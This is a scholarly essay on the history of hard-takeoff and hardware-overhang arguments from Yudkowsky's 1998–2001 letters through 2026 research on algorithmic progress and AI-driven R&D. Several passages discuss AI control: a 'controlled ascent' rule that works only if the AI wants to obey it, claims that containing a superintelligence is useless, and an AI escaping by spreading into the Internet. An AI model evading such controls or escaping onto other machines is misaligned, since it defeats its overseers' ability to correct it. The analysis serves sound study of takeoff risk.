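A takeoff that depends on a missing idea could come with little warning, since someone may have the idea next month or in thirty years. People could watch the takeoff approach if computing power alone decided the date. Yudkowsky expected little warning for a slightly different reason. He told the SL4 list in August 2001 that he thought he knew how to build enough parts for a hard takeoff, but did not know which of them were necessary. He could not rule out a takeoff just because his team had not yet built some particular part, since an AI has advantages that humans lack and might manage without it.

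In the same letter he defined a hard takeoff more exactly than before. In a hard takeoff, the AI has begun to improve itself without needing significant further human input, and it does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. This is a separate event from the AI's first changes to its own code. He divided the work into three stages, probably the ones he had mentioned in his note on the old plan.

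- In stage I the team tries to reach general intelligence, and the AI modifies itself only in unintelligent ways.
- In stage II the AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
- In stage III people teach the AI until its skills reach human level, or it acquires more computing power, or both, until the singularity.

He then gave three answers about when a takeoff would begin. A cautious forecaster should assume that humanlike intelligence would come only in stage III, after a great deal of work. Someone planning for safety should assume that a takeoff could begin in stage II or even stage I. His own best guess was that the takeoff would begin after the AI had humanlike intelligence but well before it equalled a human. He still did not treat design as the only factor, since additional hardware is one of the two routes through stage III.

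*Creating Friendly AI* makes the same distinction between two kinds of caution. Yudkowsky wrote that a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design for the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Someone designing a safe AI should therefore plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours, even though a cautious forecaster would assume months or years. The designer should also plan for a takeoff that starts in a system without general intelligence. Yudkowsky also thought that an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

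Yudkowsky therefore wanted safety work done early. In the August letter he insisted that the structure of the AI's benevolence be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or became significantly creative in modelling itself. His 1999 plan had treated a fast AI project as the main protection against nanotechnology. He now saw the project itself as a source of danger, and thought its programmers had to prepare for a takeoff that might begin earlier than they intended.

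One precaution was a *controlled ascent*, in which the AI slows down so that its programmers can keep up. In his example, the AI counts the improvements it has made since they last checked it. Up to 50,000 improvements, it gives further long-term growth a value of +1,000. Beyond that, the value drops to −100, and the AI stops working towards growth and calls the programmers. If it still reaches 51,000, the value falls to −10,000 and the AI suspends itself until they arrive.

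Counting changes is a crude measure, because a single change to the architecture might matter more than 50,000 small ones. The rule also works only if the AI wants to obey it. And if a less careful project is close behind, the ascent has to be fast enough to keep the lead, which limits how long the programmers can spend checking.

The change of strategy also meant that other people might get less warning. Under the old plan, thousands of outside programmers would have worked on the code and used early versions in their own products. A private team would still reach milestones, from billiard balls to tic-tac-toe, but outsiders would know only what the team chose to publish.

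More recent writers still disagree about whether a small project could take the world by surprise. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), describes the scenario typical of Yudkowsky's later writing, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. A commenter on the essay objected that the world would have more than a year's notice, because someone with a much bigger cluster would train a system able to automate large parts of AI research at least that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

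Yudkowsky's falling line of 2001 supports the objection, since a project with more computing power should succeed earlier with cruder ideas. But the objection depends on cruder ideas producing something impressive on a big enough machine. If a mind needs all its main parts, as a body needs its heart, an unfinished mind may do nothing remarkable on any computer, and adding the last part could make a sudden difference. But Yudkowsky also expected that a mind with all its parts would be very stupid at first, and its builders might see that stage coming to an end. He did not know how long the stage would last. In 2002 he wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that.

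## Would working code take off on the machine it already runs on?

A takeoff lasting days or weeks leaves no time to build new chip factories. Unless the AI can buy or seize other computers, it has to become transhuman on the machine that runs its first version. In August 1999 Jeff Davis, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked how such a machine could have enough room.

### Davis's objection

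Davis expected a government to develop AI cautiously, behind layers of security, with off switches and controlled access. On 3 August Yudkowsky replied that runaway self-improvement was "a technical artifact, not a social one". He wrote that containing a superintelligence was useless, and that a slow rise would stay slow only while the AI's builders could persuade it to cooperate.

Davis answered on 7 August that the hardware would set a limit whatever anyone wanted. If a machine was just big enough for the first version of the AI, even its most improved successor would have only that machine to run on. He granted that better code might produce a substantial jump, but asked how the jump could be unbounded. He concluded that people could control the process by conventional means. They would experiment to learn how the size of the jump depended on the program and the machine, then add hardware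 while watching the AI for signs of "attitude".

Yudkowsky replied the same day. He guessed that a first-stage seed AI would be "so massively inefficient" that its hardware should easily be enough for a transhuman intelligence, once an intelligence slightly below that level was writing the code. He did not know whether the same hardware would be enough for a superintelligence.

Both men therefore accepted that a fixed machine imposes a ceiling. Its height depends on a ratio:

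room for improvement = best attainable efficiency ÷ efficiency of the first version.

Davis was right that this ratio is finite, but Yudkowsky's argument only required it to be large, and he guessed that it was. Neither estimated it in the exchange, though Yudkowsky referred Davis to *Singularity Analysis*, where he had worked through an example the year before.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would carry out Davis's experiments, because the last seed AIs written by people would be too expensive to run several times. This objection holds only if the AI needs one of the world's largest machines. A more general problem is that an AI with slightly too little power may stall at a bottleneck that one with slightly more gets past, so a series of small jumps on small machines would not rule out a big jump on the next machine. But Yudkowsky had allowed in *Singularity Analysis* that the right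 limit on power might hold even a transhuman AI in place until technology advanced, which is close to the control Davis wanted.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set out his side as a formal argument, but his letters and *Singularity Analysis* supply four premises.

1. When a seed AI first works, its code uses the machine far less efficiently than it could.
2. The AI can find much of the missing efficiency itself, with no other hardware.
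3. The computing power that this frees makes the AI more intelligent.
4. The gains continue until the AI is transhuman.

If all four hold, an AI that works at all will become transhuman on the machine it started on. This is an early form of the hardware overhang idea, in which the unused capacity is inside the AI's own machine, hidden by bad code.

### How inefficient the first version would be

Yudkowsky's example in *Singularity Analysis* starts with an AI that needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. He thought this possible because nobody knew the brain's architecture or how it wires itself, so a program that imitated it would be clumsy. The AI might take up 10% of the whole Internet of 2018 and still run "at glacial speeds". Once its code became as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would occupy only 1% of the machine, leaving the other 99% free.

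The 1% figure is, if anything, too high. A program as efficient as a brain would need 1% of this machine to equal a person, but the first version in the example is "crude and almost unconscious", so its original ability would take up less than that.

His opposite case, in which the AI might stay at human level for up to ten years, leaves no such room. The programmers' code is already more efficient than a brain, and the AI runs on a tenth of a brain's power. It is "human-equivalent" only in the sense that fast, exact computation makes up for the mental abilities it lacks.

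The table compares the two cases with one halfway between them, showing how efficient the code would have to become, relative to a brain, to free 99% of the machine. Only the first row is Yudkowsky's calculation. For simplicity, every row treats the first version as equal to a person.

| Power the first version needs | Its efficiency | Efficiency that would free 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 brains | a hundredth of a brain's | equal to a brain's |
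| 1 brain | equal to a brain's | 100 times a brain's |
| a tenth of a brain | 10 times a brain's | 1,000 times a brain's |

The first row is the only one whose required efficiency is known to be possible, because brains already have it. In the other rows the AI has to be far more efficient than brains, the only example of general intelligence, which may be possible. Yudkowsky (2013) later argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the brain's algorithms are nowhere near optimal, and gave the example that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He admitted that this was an impression from long acquaintance with cognitive science and that no single study established it.

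The first premise is therefore most secure when the first AI needs a lot of computing power. But in January 2001 Yudkowsky cut his estimate of the power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If the cut applied to the first working program, it moved that program from the top of the table to below the bottom row. The AI could then come sooner, but the brain was no longer evidence that its code had much room to improve.

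Researchers still have to guess at this ratio. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model an AI that takes over AI research. One of their main parameters is how far current software is from its effective limits. They estimate this distance separately from the returns to research, which correspond to how quickly the AI approaches those limits.

### Whether the AI could find the missing efficiency

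An AI can't benefit from room for improvement unless it can find the improvements. In his reply to Davis, Yudkowsky assumed that an almost transhuman intelligence was already writing the code. But the first version in his example is "almost unconscious", so something else has to make it nearly transhuman before his answer applies.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected people to do much of this work before the breakthrough, which would leave less room for improvement afterward. Suppose the first version wastes 99% of its machine and the programmers, over several years, make the code ten times as efficient. They will probably use the freed capacity for new abilities. When the AI starts to redesign itself, only a tenfold improvement remains before it reaches the brain's efficiency. More room than that may remain, since the new abilities will bring new clumsy code. But the remaining room depends on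 how efficient the code is when the AI can first take over its own design, and by then it may be much more efficient than the first version that ran.

On 8 September 1998 Hanson questioned whether an isolated seed AI would find enough big improvements. He argued that the easy ones come first, and that in human history the whole economy improves together, mostly by accumulating many small gains. Two days later he added that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson Lenat himself drew from Eurisko, that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge.

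Even if Hanson was right about this, the first version could be very inefficient. Code can become a hundred times as efficient through two tenfold improvements or through 463 improvements of 1% each. In the second case, the time to takeoff depends on how long the AI needs to find and test one small change. All 463 take less than eight hours at a minute each, but almost nine years at a week each. Lenat's lesson is more damaging, because if the AI lacks knowledge of the world, freeing 99% of its processors does not supply it.

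Testing also uses hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, considers the modern version of the question in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, where a "software-only singularity" is a takeoff driven by better programs without more computers. He notes that better algorithms have come from an industry whose hardware was growing faster than its workforce, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced them. He guesses, based partly on a poll, that AI researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. By that estimate, a shortage of hardware slows research, but much less than proportionally. Yudkowsky's first AI would have a severe shortage because it fills its machine. It could test a new version of itself only on a small scale or by giving up some of its own computing power.

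Yudkowsky later thought that this step might fail for weak AIs. In the 2013 paper he considered the possibility that an AI less able than a computer scientist cannot improve itself to human level on any affordable amount of computing power, just as mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. People would then have to keep improving the AI until it could do computer science. Almost the entire range in dispute lies between an improved optimizing compiler and a very fast John von Neumann, the mathematician he used as his example of extreme intelligence. His median guess was that self-improvement takes off far above the level of the compiler but well below that of the fast von Neumann.

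### What the spare 99% would buy

If the AI reaches the brain's efficiency and frees 99% of its machine's computing power, it could use that power to run copies of itself, run faster, or become a better mind.

It could run at least 99 copies. A hundred programs would be a useful research team if each were as capable as a good programmer, but not if each were only as capable as the crude first version, and copying a program does not make it more intelligent. Copies also help least when each discovery depends on the one before. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that Intel does not get new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers.

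Running faster avoids that problem, because a single mind can take the steps in order. At a hundred times the speed, a year of thought takes less than four days. Spare processors do not automatically give this speed. If a twentieth of the work has to happen in sequence, a hundred times as many processors finish the whole job only about 17 times faster. Max More's point about experiments also applies, since a faster mind still has to wait for their results. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers, not the equipment, limit the pace. He made exceptions for astronomy and high-energy physics, where every minute of instrument time is scheduled.

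The third use, a better mind, is what Yudkowsky meant in 1998. He thought that adding neurons to a mental ability brings speed, a wider search, less effort and finer perception, and that finer perception is the most like real intelligence. His example was an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a *letter*. It has learned something missed by six billion people who know a trillion words but lack the concept. He also cited the chess computer Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, as proof that a simple search with enough brute force can play qualitatively better chess.

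The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that extra computing power generally has this effect. According to a *Summary* of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so on this view the spare 99% would yield between six and seven equal steps of improvement. That might be enough to take an AI from just below the best humans to just above them, but hardly from almost unconscious to transhuman.

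In 2013 Yudkowsky used human evolution to answer this type of argument. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so a very large gain in ability did not need an exponential increase in hardware. But he attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, and added that if size alone had been enough, evolution would probably have produced that gain much sooner. His evidence therefore supports redesigning a mind to use extra capacity, but gives little reason to think that the capacity alone would make the mind better.

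The argument depends on different uses at different stages of the AI's development. While the AI is far below human level, copies and speed achieve little, and it has to become a better mind. Once it can program as well as its creators, running a hundred times faster might be enough to complete the takeoff, even if no single thought is cleverer than a person's.

### How far the gains have to go

Yudkowsky expected the AI to use up the spare 99% of its computing power, but thought that by then it would probably have freed more by making its code still more efficient. For that to happen, the feedback would have to be as strong as he had assumed in his exchange with Hanson, and neither of them had a measurement of it.

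His claim against Davis was modest in one respect, because an AI slightly more intelligent than the best human is already transhuman. For a hard takeoff, the AI must also get off its original machine by developing nanotechnology, as in his fixed-power example of October 1998. A slightly transhuman AI might not be able to do this, and Yudkowsky had told Davis that he could not promise a superintelligence. Davis could therefore have accepted the reply and still asked whether the most intelligent AI possible on the original machine would be intelligent enough to obtain a bigger one.

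Davis had assumed that the AI would be locked in. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with network access could spread into the Internet if it understood its own architecture. This takeoff would happen on other people's machines and would depend on there being enough of them.

### Whether the computers of the day were enough

Yudkowsky sometimes made a different claim, that the computers of the late 1990s were already sufficient for a transhuman AI. He put it most strongly on 18 September 1998, while defending *Staring into the Singularity* against Hanson, when he wrote, "We passed the point of no return in 1996." He thought he could have a transhuman AI running within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project, or government crash programme. He thought it would take about ten years with substantially less power, and that a large fraction of the existing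 Internet would be enough. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

That is a claim about the total hardware in the world. The claim he made to Davis, that the first working AI will have room to spare, is about the match between a program and its machine, and would be just as true or false in 2050. People can easily confuse the two because both imply that nobody has to wait for better chips. Yet each can be true without the other, as his two cases from Yudkowsky's letter of 7 September 1998 show:

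| | Are the computers of 1998 enough? | Does the first AI have room to spare? |
|---|---|---|
| It needs 100 brains | probably not; it might need a tenth of the Internet of 2018 | yes, up to 99% of its machine |
| It needs a tenth of a brain | yes, perhaps on the Internet of 1998 | no, and it may stall for up to ten years |

The sooner an AI can run, the less room it has to improve, and the AI with the most room may have to wait twenty years for hardware that can run it. To take off on the hardware of 1998, the first version must be inefficient enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, yet still fit on existing computers. The Internet of 1998 might have been large enough for that, but *Singularity Analysis* does not show that it was.

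The evidence is also mixed on whether he believed the claim about existing computers. He made it boldly in September 1998, but *The Plan to Singularity* considers a case where adequate hardware does not exist and the team has to wait. The claim about spare room appears in both 1998 and 1999, each time as a guess, and it fits the plan better. If a team needs to rent a supercomputer for only a few days, the AI has to do nearly all its growing on that machine.

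By 2013 Yudkowsky was less sure even of this. He discussed an objection much like Davis's, which he had heard mostly from friends. It held that the first advanced AI might be slow while already using a large share of all available computing power, and so be hard to speed up. He found this difficult to analyse because he expected good algorithms to matter more than large machines, but he could not rule it out. He then gave essentially the same reply as in 1999, that an AI with worse code on more hardware should gain more from better code, but added that he was "generally uncertain about this point".

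### Later definitions of hardware overhang

In 2010 Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, who had disputed Moravec's brain estimate in 1998, described a hardware overhang with a different cause. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that human-level AI would exist before 2060 because cheap hardware would pass the power of a brain within a few decades and human-level software would follow within about two more decades. Sandberg explained what follows if the software comes late in a blog post the same year, *Why early singularities are softer*.

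If hardware is the obstacle, he reasoned, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and progress will at first be no faster than the growth of hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving long after they pass the power of a brain. When somebody finds the right program, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once, or faster or bigger ones, and the change could be very sudden. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a ten-year delay produces a hundredfold surplus, the same factor as in Yudkowsky's example.

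Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made a similar argument the next year. Salamon (2011) wrote that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time the software is ready there may be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed. She listed copying as a separate advantage. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines a hardware overhang as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI.

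All these versions share Yudkowsky's basic idea that ability can jump without new hardware because a working program has more computing power than it needs, but they give a new cause for the surplus. In the later versions, it builds up while chips improve and programmers fail to produce a working AI, and it consists mostly of other computers. Yudkowsky's surplus comes from bad code and is there from the start, even if the AI arrives early and takes up all of the world's biggest computer. Shulman and Salamon worked for the institute he had helped to found, but that alone does not show that they took the idea from his letters.

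The two kinds of surplus multiply. If an AI wastes 99% of its machine's computing power and a hundred such machines are available, it has room for a ten-thousandfold increase. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) covers both kinds by comparing the computing power that the available infrastructure can supply with the power that a given ability requires. When software arrives late, the supply has had time to grow, and better code reduces the requirement. Davis in effect objected that supply and requirement are equal when the first AI starts, and Yudkowsky answered that the requirement would then fall.

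Outside hardware can also help in the opposite case, where an AI stalls, because its builders can buy it more machines. In 2013 Yudkowsky described how this could go wrong. An AI's gains are dying away, but its early results excite some careless group, which runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware increases the return on every improvement, and the gains become self-sustaining. He saw very little way to estimate how likely this was.

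Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff. A late takeoff could be smooth, though, if extra computing power helps as little as Thorstad thinks, or if the AI still needs slow experiments. The surplus of computing power may also never build up. If unfinished AIs already work better on bigger machines, developers will run each one on the largest they can afford, so the first human-level AI will start near that limit however late it comes.

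The causes also call for different precautions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that cheap hardware would let small teams build a superintelligence, in the worst case on a single personal computer, and suggests that large, well-funded teams spend heavily to stay at the frontier of hardware. Sandberg thought it might be safer to reach AI early, while hardware was still scarce. He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to. Neither precaution would stop an AI from making better use of the machine it already runs on. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that deliberately building a slow AI on a huge amount of hardware, to give people time to react, might have the opposite effect, because the AI would have more computing power to use as its code improved.

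## Has hardware or design limited AI in practice?

In 2018 the fastest supercomputer, Summit, passed 10^17 operations per second, the highest figure Yudkowsky had used for the brain. AI has improved greatly since the 1990s, and later writers have used its history to defend both his hardware account and his program design account.

### Yudkowsky's later case for design

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary dialogue, set in 1988, in which he argues with Moravec. Moravec's character predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to reach 10^13 ops. Yudkowsky's character replies that the date depends on three things:

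- how fast computing power grows
- how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge

Only the first follows a steady curve, and people know almost nothing about the third. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. His example is a joke law of his own, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could get a date from it without knowing today's minimum. The same was true of his 2001 account, in which the intelligence needed to build an AI falls as computers improve.

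Moravec's character defends his forecast well, saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years, which is right if computing power doubles every year. But this defence covers only errors in estimating how much computation the brain does. However well Moravec understood the retina, his forecast would have been off by 20 doublings if the best program anyone could write in 2010 had needed a million times the computing power of a brain.

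Yudkowsky also argues that the brain's total number of operations is the wrong target, because a computer would use its operations differently. He repeats his argument from January 2001 that the brain, because its neurons are slow, must do in parallel what a fast chip could do in sequence. He adds that transistors are exact, while synapses are noisy, so the brain needs more of them to compensate. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit, and thinks evolution's software for general intelligence, which is much younger than neurons, must be inefficient too. He is confident that a good enough builder could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain uses.

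The energy argument is the weakest of these, because wasting energy on each operation is different from using more operations than necessary. The others make it plausible that a perfect program would need less computing than a brain does. But the date depends on how much computing the programs people actually write would need, and these arguments do not establish that.

The dialogue is a little unfair to Moravec, because his date depended on cheap computers, not on the $10 million machine he expected by 2010. But the history of supercomputers is stronger evidence against a simple hardware account than the dialogue suggests. In a footnote, Yudkowsky credits Moravec with almost exactly predicting when supercomputers would reach 10^13 ops, and gives the actual year as 2008. According to the speeds Bostrom recorded, the fastest machine passed that mark in about 2000. Nobody could make that machine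 think, although it was as powerful as Moravec's first estimate of the brain and existed about ten years before he expected it.

### The case that Moravec was right

The opposite reading appears in Gwern Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026). Branwen, who had earlier written the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", prepared the list for another journalist's interview. The first question is why Moravec has been silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication". Another includes the claim that until recently hardly anyone believed computing power would be converted into intelligence. The case behind the list is serious, although Branwen produced it quickly with a prompt, so the wording may be a language model's.

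It rests mainly on language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Eth and Davidson (2025) write in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was basically a larger version of GPT-2. They say GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation, write working code and translate. OpenAI had also made minor changes and used much more text, but no new theory of intelligence came between the two. This is very close to the combination of simple principles and a lot of hardware that Yudkowsky had rejected in *The Plan to Singularity*. His 2002 list of methods that researchers kept overrating also included neural networks.

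Moravec's price forecasts have also held up. The questions call his 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 remarkably accurate, and if anything it was too cautious. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that could do about that many arithmetic operations a second. In 2025 its best card for home computers reached 10^14, which Moravec had predicted in 1998 would happen before 2030.

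Even the main advance in design fits Moravec's argument that researchers need fast machines to find out which ideas work. That advance was the transformer, the architecture language models use, which replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power a developer uses. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts that advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Epoch AI also found that some improvements of this kind do nothing on small machines, or even do harm. A researcher with only a small computer might have tried and discarded them.

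There are three problems with calling this a vindication. The first is that companies increased their spending instead of waiting, as Moravec did, for chips to become cheap. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys has been rising much more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Over five years, those rates multiply budgets by about 500 and the computing power per dollar by about 8. Most of the growth in training runs therefore came from decisions to spend more, which nobody could have predicted from chip prices.

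Moravec also expected robots to advance first, matching the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before those of a human. Instead, programs learned to write and reason while robots remained clumsy, as Branwen points out in two of his questions.

The third problem is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Modern developers use an enormous amount of computing power to train a model, but running it afterward takes relatively little. One of the questions is whether training or running a model is the better comparison with a brain. Without an answer, it is unclear which date his estimate should predict.

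### How fast the software has improved

Both stories are selective, so several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress comes from software. Because most tests of AI become too easy within months or years, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that links the tests and places every AI model's ability and every test's difficulty on a single scale. They could then compare models that had never taken the same test, and combine the scores with data on each model's training compute (the total number of operations used in training). According to Epoch AI's summary, of the same title, developers each year need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, software efficiency doubles every four and a half months.

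"Software" here means everything except the amount of computing, so it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The method also cannot show what produced the improvements, many of which came from experiments on growing numbers of chips.

Other estimates differ a lot. An earlier study, covering 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, had found a threefold fall per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute up to that time. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objected that the result comes mostly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a huge amount of computing to make up for poor algorithms. Almost any later model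 looks like a great advance over such a wasteful starting point. The objection is reasonable, and the estimate depends heavily on whether new models are compared with the most efficient old ones or with the biggest.

Another approach is to track what users pay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how the lowest price of reaching a given score changed over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They also fell much faster just after a model first reached a score than two years later, possibly because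 companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They also cite earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

| Estimate | What gets smaller | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | training compute for a given ability | about 6-fold |
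| MIRI | lowest training compute so far for a given ability | 16- to 60-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | price of a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, chips only | price of computing | about 1.5-fold |

Dividing the 13-fold fall by the last row leaves an almost 9-fold fall that cheaper chips do not explain. Not all of that can be credited to better code. Prices include profit margins, and one reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so users may be paying less than the service costs. A developer can also train a small model for much longer than usual, so that it gives the same answers as a large one at a lower price. The AI is then cheaper for the user partly because the developer used more hardware earlier.

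### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish what they know about their own models, which is more than outsiders know. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in its models' abilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

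That count includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Kaplan's claim is also stronger than the industry-wide figures suggest. Budgets grow 3.5-fold and chips improve 1.5-fold each year, so training compute grows about fivefold, nearly as much as the sixfold gain from software. Anthropic may be better at software than its competitors, but outsiders cannot check this.

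Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the rest of what he wrote, because training the final model is only one use of a company's chips. They also serve customers and run the experiments that show which algorithms work. Epoch AI's list *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If much of this went into experiments, the better algorithms depended partly on hardware. Neither source gives the amount spent on experiments.

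The figure of 10^26 can also be compared with what the old brain estimates would have predicted. A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second, as in Moravec's estimate, needs about 32,000 years to perform 10^26. With Yudkowsky's 10^17 it needs 32 years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. This match is unimpressive because the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and one of them happened to land nearby.

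### Could software progress continue without more chips?

If better algorithms depend on more experiments, progress should slow down when the supply of chips does. If they depend mostly on researchers, AI that does the research could keep improving itself on the chips that already exist. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, examined the second possibility. They use a ratio that is also called *r*:

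r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then arrives sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because improvements get harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

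Yudkowsky and Hanson lacked this kind of number in 1998. Eth and Davidson estimated r from several areas of computing. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given quality fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compared such rates with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. If so, AI that can automate its own development might become dramatically more capable within months without additional chips.

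They discuss two obstacles. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. They respond to both by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the process might speed itself up. That may be true, but Greenblatt's point about growing hardware applies here too. If extra chips did part of the work in the past, then dividing by the number of people alone overestimates r.

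In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) has since examined one part of this problem. Some algorithms bring larger gains on larger training runs, so part of the measured gain from a new algorithm may come from the extra hardware. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain without more hardware, the company should run the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, where in this example they are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones.

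Davidson considers this a small correction because he thinks companies compare their algorithms every few months, and the scale changes little in between. But even a small correction could matter if r is close to 1. In his example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so the process would slow down instead of accelerating. He asks companies to publish the data that would resolve the question.

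Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that better algorithms come from spending on compute. This rules out a takeoff through software alone in their model. They apply the model to the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow progress generally.

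The two models give completely different predictions of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, but both fit the past because compute, researchers and software all grew together. The best test would be a case in which only one of these stopped growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek is close to such a case. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, but it trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. However, DeepSeek could build on what other companies had learned with far more hardware, so its success does not show that the whole field could keep advancing with a fixed supply of chips.

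### The acceleration of 2026 and the newest forecasts

By late 2026 researchers had some evidence about AI helping to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark score about 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain this, and guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed was due to AI.

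This would be the best evidence so far for a feedback loop that runs through software. But the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

Anthropic's speed-up may have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic may have made the same improvement a year later. If so, the speed-up came from a new training method that uses a lot of computing power, and neither old account explains it well.

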